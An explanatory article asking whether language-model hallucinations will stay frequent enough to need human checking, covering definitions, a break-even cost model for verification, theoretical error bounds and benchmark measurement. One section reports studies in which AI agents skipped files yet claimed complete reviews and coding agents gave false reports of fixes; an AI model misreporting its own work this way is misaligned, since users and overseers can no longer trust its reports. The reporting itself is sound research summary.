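# Will Language Models Keep Hallucinating Often Enough to Need Human Verification?

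## What counts as a hallucination, and when an output needs checking

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do tools that summarise medical records, draft legal documents and write software. Much of the text they produce is right. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as if it were true, and it reads as smoothly as the rest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different confident answers, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

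Human verification means checking a model's output against evidence before relying on it. In some tasks, this takes nearly as long as doing the work unaided. Whether models will keep hallucinating often enough to need verification therefore depends on how long checking takes as well as how often they make errors.

### Factual errors and unfaithful output

Whether a statement is false or unsupported depends on what it is checked against, and researchers have used several standards. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) reviewed definitions used since the early work on machine translation and argued that each assumes a "reference world", a body of truth against which to judge the model's claims. Suppose a user gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. If the model replies that Holmes is fictional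 and has no address, its answer is wrong according to the passage but correct about the real world.

Two kinds of failure matter most for checking. A factual error conflicts with the facts of the world, as when a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. Unfaithful output contradicts, or adds to, a source that the user supplied. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. A checker has to find evidence to catch a factual error but needs only the article to catch the unfaithful summary, so the second check often takes less work.

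An output can be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers Paris, it has named the real host city but misreported the document. Similarly, a description of what contracts usually provide doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular contract provides.

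Much of the literature instead uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, and the meaning of "extrinsic" has shifted. In work on summarisation, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it, so both are unfaithful to the source. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Counts of extrinsic hallucinations from two papers can therefore measure different things.

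### Neighbouring faults

A summary can mislead by what it leaves out, even if it contains nothing false. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 machine-written summaries of patient charts. The comments included 46 instances of missing information and 5 of hallucination. One summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. One hallucination changed a "severe" narrowing of the aortic valve to "moderate", a dangerous kind of unfaithful output. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 with a small input limit, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. But Kahl and colleagues also point out that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations. This is true whatever the model, because readers have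 to go back to the source to find what a summary left out, while a false sentence is at least in front of them to question. Definitions differ on whether omissions are separate from hallucinations, and *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, adopts a scheme that counts clinically consequential omissions as a type of hallucination.

Faulty reasoning starts from true premises and arrives at a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, classifies logical inconsistency as unfaithful output, while Liu and colleagues separate planning errors from hallucination because a model can make them even when its facts are correct. Some evidence suggests the separation is useful. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on the kind of document work that financial firms do daily. All four copied defined fields from fund documents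 without a mistake. Their overall accuracy fell to about 80% when they had to decide whether a closing balance followed from an opening balance and a log of 15 to 24 transactions, and to state any discrepancy. A checker who only confirmed that each quoted figure appeared in the document could approve a wrong total.

Outdated facts are a borderline case. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics were the Tokyo Games of 2021. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned. They also separate the two because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will fabricate less, but correcting an outdated fact requires newer information. The answer is still a factual error when checked against the world, and it misleads the reader as much as a hallucination would.

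The newest of these faults occurs in agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files and running commands, and then sometimes misreport what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, each small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent did not look at every file, even though seeing a single distinctive line of a file was enough to count. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. The models were under no pressure to conceal anything. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In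 one session, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish such reports from hallucination because they are checked against the agent's own record of its actions, which the agent can consult, rather than against the world or a source text. Under the broader definition from Liu and colleagues, they could count as hallucinations, with the record as the reference world. Under either definition, a user can learn very little from a model's score on a factual quiz about how often it misreports its own work.

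A human check is meant to catch all of these faults, since any of them can harm someone who relies on the output. The checker needs different evidence for each fault.

| Fault | Is it a hallucination? | What the checker must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Yes | Evidence from outside |
| Unfaithful output | Yes | The source supplied to the model |
| Outdated fact | Yes by the facts of the world; no by consistency with training data | Evidence from outside, of recent date |
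| Omission | Usually not | The whole source, for what the output lacks |
| Faulty reasoning | Definitions disagree | The steps, worked through again |
| Agent's false report of its work | Usually a separate category | The log of actions and the finished work |

### Pretraining, calibration and abstention

Most of what a model can state without looking anything up comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model also absorbs the errors and outdated information in that text, which ends at a fixed cutoff date. Nothing in the text labels sentences as true or false. OpenAI compares the difficulty to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs by their appearance, but it can't learn to tell a pet's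 birthday from its picture. Learning to spell is like telling cats from dogs, while learning one-off facts is like guessing birthdays. Later stages of training remove only some of the resulting errors.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Such a model may still make many errors, but its confidence levels indicate where they are likely to be. This signal can fail, because models can repeat a popular misconception with complete confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing and that a confident one need not be correct.

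A model abstains when it says it does not know or declines to answer. OpenAI compared two older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Their accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was nearly equal, at 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. When a model abstains, the user must find the answer elsewhere. Abstention also did not make gpt-5-thinking-mini's remaining answers safe, since more than half of them (26 out of every 48) were wrong.

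*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the confidence a model needs before answering depend on the penalty for an error. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses three. If a model has probability x of being right, its expected score from answering is x − 3(1 − x), which is positive only when x is above 75%. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold rises to 90%. In the paper's example, an invented meaning for an acronym does little damage, but an invented weight limit for a lift may do a lot. The person who receives the answer must similarly choose whether to rely on it or take the time to check it.

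### The break-even error rate

To test whether language models hallucinate "often enough to need human verification", we need a number for "enough", which we can calculate from four quantities. Let p be the chance that an output contains a material error, meaning one that would matter to the output's use. Let d be the chance that the checker catches such an error, L the loss it would cause if nobody caught it, and c the cost of the check.

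Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the user pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the checker misses, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second sum is smaller than the first when

p × d × L > c.

A check saves money only when the error rate is above the break-even rate, c / (d × L).

Take a check that costs $20 and catches 80% of material errors. The figures are illustrative, and only the loss varies.

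| Loss from an uncaught error | Break-even error rate | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | One output in 2 |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | One output in 200 |
| $100,000 | 0.025% | One output in 4,000 |

Suppose a model makes a material error in 2% of its outputs. On the $50 task, a check costs $20 and prevents 80 cents of expected loss, so it isn't worth doing. On the $5,000 task it prevents $80, and on the $100,000 task $1,600. The same model with the same error rate therefore needs no check in one job and a check of every output in another. If the loss were $20, the break-even error rate would be 125%, so no error rate could justify the check.

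We can then use evidence to answer the title question for each task by asking whether p will stay above c / (d × L) for the models that people actually use. Knowing that the error rate is falling is not enough, because a model that improves from 2% to 1% stays on the same side of this threshold in all three rows of the table.

Choosing p requires care because published hallucination rates are shares of different things (questions, answers, sentences, documents), and few of them count only errors that matter. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, describes a pilot study of 356 machine-drafted clinical notes. Omissions occurred in 18% of cases and hallucinations in 11.5%, but only 5.3% had an error that might do serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The last figure is the relevant one for a hospital worried about serious harm. *AI health literacy as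 a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes in which the hallucination rate was 1.47%. Of those hallucinations, 44% were significant enough to affect a patient's care, or roughly 0.65% of all sentences. Because a note has many sentences, the chance of a significant error somewhere in it can be much higher.

The value of d depends on the kind of fault as well as on the checker. A checker who reads a summary without opening the source may catch an absurd claim but will catch almost no omissions. A lower d raises the break-even rate. If the checker in the example caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, the rate for the $5,000 task would double to 1%. The rate rises because the check is worth less, not because the output is safer, and the money might be better spent on a more effective check.

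*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a closely related rule for chains of agents in which each passes its work to the next. A more thorough check is worthwhile when its extra cost is no more than the loss, multiplied by the chance of an error that the check could reach and by the gain in detection. The check in that model covers only errors inherited from an earlier step, so even a perfect check has limited value when most failures arise in the step that follows it.

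The formula omits the cost of false alarms, in which a checker "corrects" something that was right. It also treats one loss of $100,000 as equal to a hundred losses of $1,000, but a small firm that the single loss would ruin has reason to check even when the error rate is well below break-even.

### Full, selective and automated checking

The statistician W. Edwards Deming studied a similar problem in manufacturing and argued that, under certain conditions, a manufacturer should inspect either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the conditions, including that a defective part always makes the final product fail its test. Inspecting every part is worthwhile when the defect rate exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of repairing the damage from a bad one. This threshold is the break-even rate above with d set to 1. People often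 act on AI output without any final test, so L may be far larger than a repair bill.

The rule is all or nothing because the inspector cannot tell one incoming part from another. Likewise, when all outputs look equally risky and carry the same stakes, the only choices are to have a person check every output (full checking) or to trust them all. If something separates the risky outputs from the safe ones, a person can check only those that are flagged, sampled or high in stakes (selective checking).

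Ahuja tried to measure how much work selective checking saves. Where a tool gave no indication of confidence, a person had to review 100% of its output, almost by definition, because the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. Where the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each element, reviewing the least confident 49% was enough to keep remaining errors within 1% of elements in 17 of 20 configurations. This is one author's study of six tasks and four models, and on one task, summarising real filings, the stated confidence was hardly better than chance at telling right from wrong. The study suggests that selective checking can work, but its 49% figure shouldn't be used for planning.

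When errors are sparse, spot-checking a fixed number of claims gives less assurance as documents get longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to be clean or to contain exactly two false claims. To be at least 80% sure that the document is clean, a checker who samples its claims and finds no errors must have tested 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. To be at least 90% sure, the checker must have tested 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

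*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when the number of checks is limited, they should go first to the outputs where a check removes the most error. These may not be the outputs most likely to be wrong, because the checker also makes mistakes and may be least reliable on the same outputs as the model.

Automated checking uses software or another model to test outputs. It can replace a person or decide which outputs a person sees. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses the second arrangement. A check that uses few resources scores each answer, and two thresholds determine whether to accept the answer, reject it or pass it to a stronger check that uses more resources. A person could do the stronger check.

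An error rate above break-even shows that some check is needed, but not that a person must check every output. Concluding that a person must check everything also requires that no usable signal picks out the risky outputs and that no cheaper checker can reduce errors enough, unless a law or professional duty requires a person to check regardless of the break-even calculation.

In the earlier $5,000 task, a person's $20 check breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. If the model's error rate is 0.8%, the check prevents $32 of expected loss, so it is worth paying for. Suppose an automated checker, at 20 cents per output, first catches half of the material errors. It prevents $20 of expected loss, so it is worth paying for too. But the error rate of the outputs that pass it is about 0.4%, and a person's check would now prevent only $16 of expected loss, less than the $20 it costs. Having a person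 check every output is therefore no longer worthwhile, even though the model has not improved.

That result depends on the two checkers failing independently. If the software lets through the same errors a person would miss, the person's d falls and human review becomes less valuable, but the losses remain. If the software shares the model's blind spots, it may catch far fewer than half of the errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* includes this kind of shared failure, in which a verifier that ordinarily errs 2% of the time errs in half of all cases, or in every case.

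## What mathematical theory says about error rates

A check is worth its cost only while the error rate stays above break-even. A proof that the rate will never fall below some level would settle the question for every task whose break-even rate is lower than that. Several papers have titles that seem to announce such a proof, but most of them show only that a language model's error rate cannot be exactly zero. A model that made one error in ten billion answers would be consistent with that result, and almost nobody would pay a person to check it.

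*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) treats whether errors occur and how often they occur as separate mathematical questions. It considers an algorithm that sees more and more valid sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. The algorithm may keep making errors forever, as long as the share of its sentences that are wrong stays within a limit. With a looser limit, it can handle some collections of languages that it cannot handle with a stricter one, but it cannot handle others at any error rate. These results concern abstract languages and do not give an error rate for chatbots.

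### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved the theorem that comes closest to giving an error rate. They released a first version of the paper as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The theorem shows that a model that has only been pretrained will make errors even if its training text contains none.

The proof replaces the hard problem of writing true statements with one that statisticians understand well, sorting statements into valid and erroneous. Kalai and colleagues call the sorting problem "is it valid?" and imagine a test for it. Half of the test items come from the training text, all of which is valid by assumption, and the other half are plausible errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can classify these items, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. It labels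 an item valid if that probability is above a fixed threshold, and erroneous otherwise.

Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the threshold rule labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
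- δ is the calibration term. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the gap between how often the model generates a text from this group and how often the training text contains one.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the rule labels valid. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half the test consists of errors. Each one therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

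The rule can also label valid texts as errors. The model assigns each of these texts a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. If δ is small, the total probability the model assigns to all texts below the threshold must be about the same as their total probability in the training text. Any of the model's probability below the threshold that is not on valid texts must be on errors.

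For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem for questions and answers, |V|/|E| is therefore 2/364, or about half a percentage point. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test items and has a δ of zero will give a wrong birthday in at least 19.4% of its replies.

The theorem is much weaker when a question has few possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so |V|/|E| is at least 1, and the theorem gives no floor above zero for any model that sorts valid answers from errors at least as well as chance. For multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound that avoids this problem.

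Their argument requires δ to be small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. Training that has reached a point where no small change improves those predictions will already have made this correction.

### Facts that appear once

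Misclassification is high where the facts follow no pattern. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier paper on this case, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), showed that a calibrated model should hallucinate at a rate close to the "missing mass", the probability that the next fact to come up was not in the training text.

Nobody can count the facts missing from a text, but Alan Turing found a way to use the facts that appear only once to estimate the chance that the next fact encountered will be a missing one. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the list. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20%.

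Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors come from birthdays the model has never seen, and it can memorise those it has seen once. Their proof uses the fact that an unseen birthday cannot have influenced training. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training ends, so no rule can distinguish the right date from the wrong ones better than chance.

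The 20% figure is approximate. With N training examples, the full bound subtracts 2/|E|, the calibration term and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For 100 million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the floor is about 18%. For one million, the sampling term alone subtracts nearly 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most the once-seen share plus a small sampling term, so nobody could prove a much higher floor for facts of this kind.

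A later paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out that the original 2023 bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of statements outside it, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities are distributed among facts. *Innovation* also distinguishes two readings of the theorem: that calibrated models hallucinate at all, and that they do so at about the rate of the missing mass. Only the second reading can help someone decide whether to check a model's output.

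That rate depends heavily on the subject. Texts mention the capitals of most countries many times, so the share of capitals seen only once is close to zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. But the date of death in a local obituary, or a detail from town meeting notes, may appear only once.

Invented references fit this account less well. Few titles should appear only once, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and others cite them, yet models have often made references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model rather than missing data, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They similarly attribute mistakes in counting letters to models being badly suited to the task, because they process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter.

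Trigram models, a type of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s, show how large this second kind of error can be. They predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern models use the whole sentence and avoid this error, so a minimum error rate for one design may not apply to another.

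### Why models go on guessing

Developers use later training to reduce the errors that pretraining leaves. In a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said that nothing in principle prevents later training from eliminating hallucinations. He and his co-authors argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers score models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release, and they end up favouring models that guess.

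Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, which uses other models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests may achieve little as long as the tests that a model's reputation depends on reward guesses.

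Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. The thresholds given earlier, 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point one, follow from a general rule. If L is the penalty in points (a score, not the dollar loss in the break-even formula) and x the probability that the model's answer is right, answering is worthwhile only when

x > L/(1 + L).

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its own scoring an "open rubric".

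Telling a model how it will be scored can change its behaviour a great deal. On SimpleQA, with no mention of scoring, GPT-5-mini got 20.8% of questions wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When told that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 76.7% wrong, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The extra guesses produced about ten wrong answers for each additional right one.

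### Four models on 4,326 questions

To see whether scoring could discourage a method that reduces hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains.

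The table compares this method with ordinary single answers when the question does not mention scoring. The accuracies are published figures. The wrong-answer shares are each model's accuracy minus its score under a one-point penalty, so rounding may make them off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, two-answer method | Wrong-answer share, single answer | Wrong-answer share, two-answer method |
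|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

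Under the two-answer method, about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining answers were still wrong, as were about 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A model can make the same mistake twice, and comparing the two answers then doesn't catch it.

The experiment also showed that the models were overconfident. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero when they gave single answers, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score with a nine-point penalty means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. In all but one case, the models abstained more often as the confidence threshold rose, but still not often enough.

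Kalai and colleagues used default settings, did not intend a controlled comparison between models, and acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident an answer must be. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular man was vice president, so its error rates do not carry over to everyday use. But the experiment shows that a user cannot yet ask for 90% reliability and count on getting it.

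### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can be entirely free of hallucinations, whatever its design or training data. The proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. Define the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input.
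2. Treat a language model as a computer program that produces an output for every input. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from f.
3. Put the models in a numbered list, with each stage of each model's training as a separate entry. Number the possible inputs too.
4. Build f so that its output on input 1 differs from that of entry 1, its output on input 2 differs from that of entry 2, and so on.
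5. Every entry is now wrong on at least one input, so every model on the list hallucinates.

With three entries and three yes-or-no questions, the construction might look like this.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Entry 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Entry 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth (f) | no | no | yes |

Reversing each answer in bold gives the truth, so every entry has at least one wrong answer. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose a correct output for each input that differs from the outputs of every entry up to that number. Entry 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input. This step needs questions with more than two possible answers. They also apply the argument to a list containing a single model, which shows that for any computable model there is some truth it fails to match. It follows that no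 model can eliminate all its hallucinations by checking its own work.

The proof constructs f from the models' own answers so that f contradicts them. Nothing suggests that drug doses or court rulings are determined this way. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list natural problems that some models must fail. One is listing every string of a given length that can be made from two characters. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings of length 40, and as the length grows, any existing model will eventually run out of time to list them all. Such tasks do exist in the real world, but few people ask models to do them.

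Xu and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that goes further than their proof. They say it is a direct corollary that models without external aids, such as a knowledge base or human control, cannot be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. But whether a decision can safely go unchecked depends on how often the model errs on that kind of decision and how much harm an error does, and the theorem gives neither figure. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover hallucinations on problems that models are able to compute. Most of the hallucinations that worry doctors and lawyers are of this kind.

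### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

Journalists have cited the computability result as evidence that hallucinations can't be stopped. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, in which a single ground truth makes every possible model err on infinitely many inputs. But it also shows that the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as small as one likes.

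A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate, if people rarely ask those questions. Suppose there are infinitely many questions, and people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. If a model answers the first 20 correctly and all the others wrongly, the chance that it gets any given user's question wrong is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

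Suzuki and colleagues prove their result with a deliberately crude program, the "rote memorizer". It stores every question in its training data with the answer, repeats that answer if the same question is asked again, and otherwise returns a blank. There are only finitely many questions up to any given length, so with enough data the program will have seen nearly all the short questions that people are likely to ask. Very long questions are rare. Errors on unseen short questions and errors on very long ones both become less frequent as the data grow.

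The proof assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions and that every training answer is acceptable. It also requires an enormous amount of data. Twenty-six letters and a space can form more than 10⁷¹ strings of 50 characters, and the amount of data that guarantees success grows exponentially with string length in the same way. Suzuki and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can guarantee success with much less data without assumptions about the structure of language. Real language is highly structured, so real models need far less, but the theorem doesn't provide an estimate of how much less.

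The result therefore removes an argument for permanent human checking but does not show that checking will end. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a law of computation. This is consistent with the lower bound on errors from Kalai and colleagues. When the training data cover nearly every likely question many times, few facts appear only once, and the bound, which depends on those facts, approaches zero.

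What counts as "negligible" also depends on the job. Suzuki and colleagues borrow their standard from information theory, where engineers ignore errors whose probability they can make as small as they like. An error rate of 0.1% would be low enough to drop the $20 check on the $5,000 task, where the check breaks even at 0.5%, but it would be four times the break-even rate for the $100,000 task.

### Conflict inside the model

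Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit in the way a model combines what it has learned. The paper pictures each reply as the outcome of an auction, in which parts of the network hold different pieces of knowledge and bid to influence the answer. An ideal reply would have four properties:

- Each part reports what it holds truthfully.
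- The credits and charges given to the parts add up to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as creating no confidence beyond what they supplied.
- Every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The reply is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Using a theorem from the economics of auctions, Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the bids can satisfy all four properties when the parts compete over the same knowledge. In the paper's simplest model, the proof requires at least one relevant fact to be common to every part. If three parts overlap in pairs but share no fact among all three, the accounts can balance.

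The theorem also assumes that the parts' knowledge is independent and that the value each part assigns to a reply changes smoothly with its knowledge. Karpowicz concedes that independence is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks, and gives two more proofs that don't require it. In one, the parts produce probabilities, and the problem arises when they give different probabilities for the word that actually comes next. The other concerns a simplified transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its combined answer always shows more confidence than the parts supplied, but the size of the excess depends on how one divides the network into parts, a choice that doesn't affect the model's output.

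Karpowicz says that the theorem does not prove that any output is false, and that a correct answer can show the same excess confidence.

One of the paper's examples shows the gap. Someone asks how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz counts the second reply as a sacrifice too, because users may find it unsatisfying, even though it contains no error for them to catch.

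### What abstention, search and later training change

People usually use products that can decline to answer, can search the web, and have gone through several more stages of training than a bare pretrained model. The table shows how far each negative result applies to these products.

| Result | Floor on the error rate? | With abstention | With search | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
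| Kalai and colleagues, pretraining bound | Yes, for calibrated models and questions like those in training | Can fall to zero | Still holds, but the floor may be much lower | Can fall to zero if calibration changes |
| Xu and colleagues, computability | No | A model that never answers never errs | Main theorem does not apply | Still holds for training on questions and answers |
| Karpowicz, conflicting knowledge | No | Counts as a weaker reply, not an error | Evidence can show support, not truth | Still holds where its conditions are met |

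Abstention can remove the floor in the first row because it affects the calibration term, δ. Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and says "I don't know" to the rest, while the model always says "I don't know". The threshold rule labels all the correct dates as errors. These make up 45% of the test, so twice the misclassification rate is 90%. The model abstains 100% of the time and the training text 10%, so δ is also 90% and the two cancel. This model makes no errors because it answers no questions. A useful model would abstain only on the birthdays it has never seen, which the theorem does not rule out.

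Vempala pointed to OpenAI's technical report, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. The 20% in the birthday example therefore reflects a tendency that developers have to train against, not a forecast for a finished chatbot. Their success depends partly on whether the tests they care about reward hallucinating less.

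As the OpenAI preprint states, its error analysis also covers models that search and retrieve documents, because Theorem 1 holds for any model that assigns probabilities to replies. But a model that has retrieved the right obituary can tell the correct birthday from the 364 wrong ones, which lowers its misclassification rate and therefore the lower bound on its error rate. If no document lists the birthday, search finds nothing, and the model must abstain or guess.

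Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to models that can draw on outside knowledge, though they doubt how well using such knowledge will work at scale. Karpowicz shows that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether a given body of evidence supports an answer. Even a perfect check of this kind would miss some factual errors, because the evidence may be wrong.

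The pretraining bound also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect errors to be more common when it doesn't hold. A particular user's error rate could be higher or lower, since someone who asks mostly about capital cities will see few errors, while someone tracing obscure ancestors may see many.

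This unevenness may be more useful than the floor, because it suggests which answers to check. Suppose a model makes no errors on widely repeated facts but errs on 20% of one-off facts, and one answer in ten concerns a one-off fact. Its overall error rate is then 2%. If an uncaught error costs $500, and a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 5%. Checking every answer would therefore lose money, but checking only the answers about one-off facts would prevent $80 of expected loss for each $20 spent.

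A checker using this rule has to guess which facts are rare, because users cannot see how often a fact appears in the training data. Names, dates and amounts from little-known sources are reasonable guesses. Checking only rare facts would still miss some errors, since models have also invented references to the kind of published work that many texts mention.

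## How hallucination rates are measured

Theory gives no error rate for a finished product, so developers and testing companies run benchmarks, which give many models the same questions or tasks and count the errors. Someone deciding whether to check a model's work needs to know p, the chance that an output contains a material error. Most benchmarks report a different quantity under a similar name. On one widely used test, two models have nearly the same overall score, but their hallucination rates are about 70% and 4%.

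### Short factual questions

The simplest tests, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, ask for short facts and give the model nothing to look them up with. In September 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google released a cleaned-up version, *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing near-duplicates and addressing faulty reference answers. A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score when the benchmark was released, at 55.6 out of 100. F1 is not a hallucination rate, and the number of wrong answers can't be calculated from it alone.

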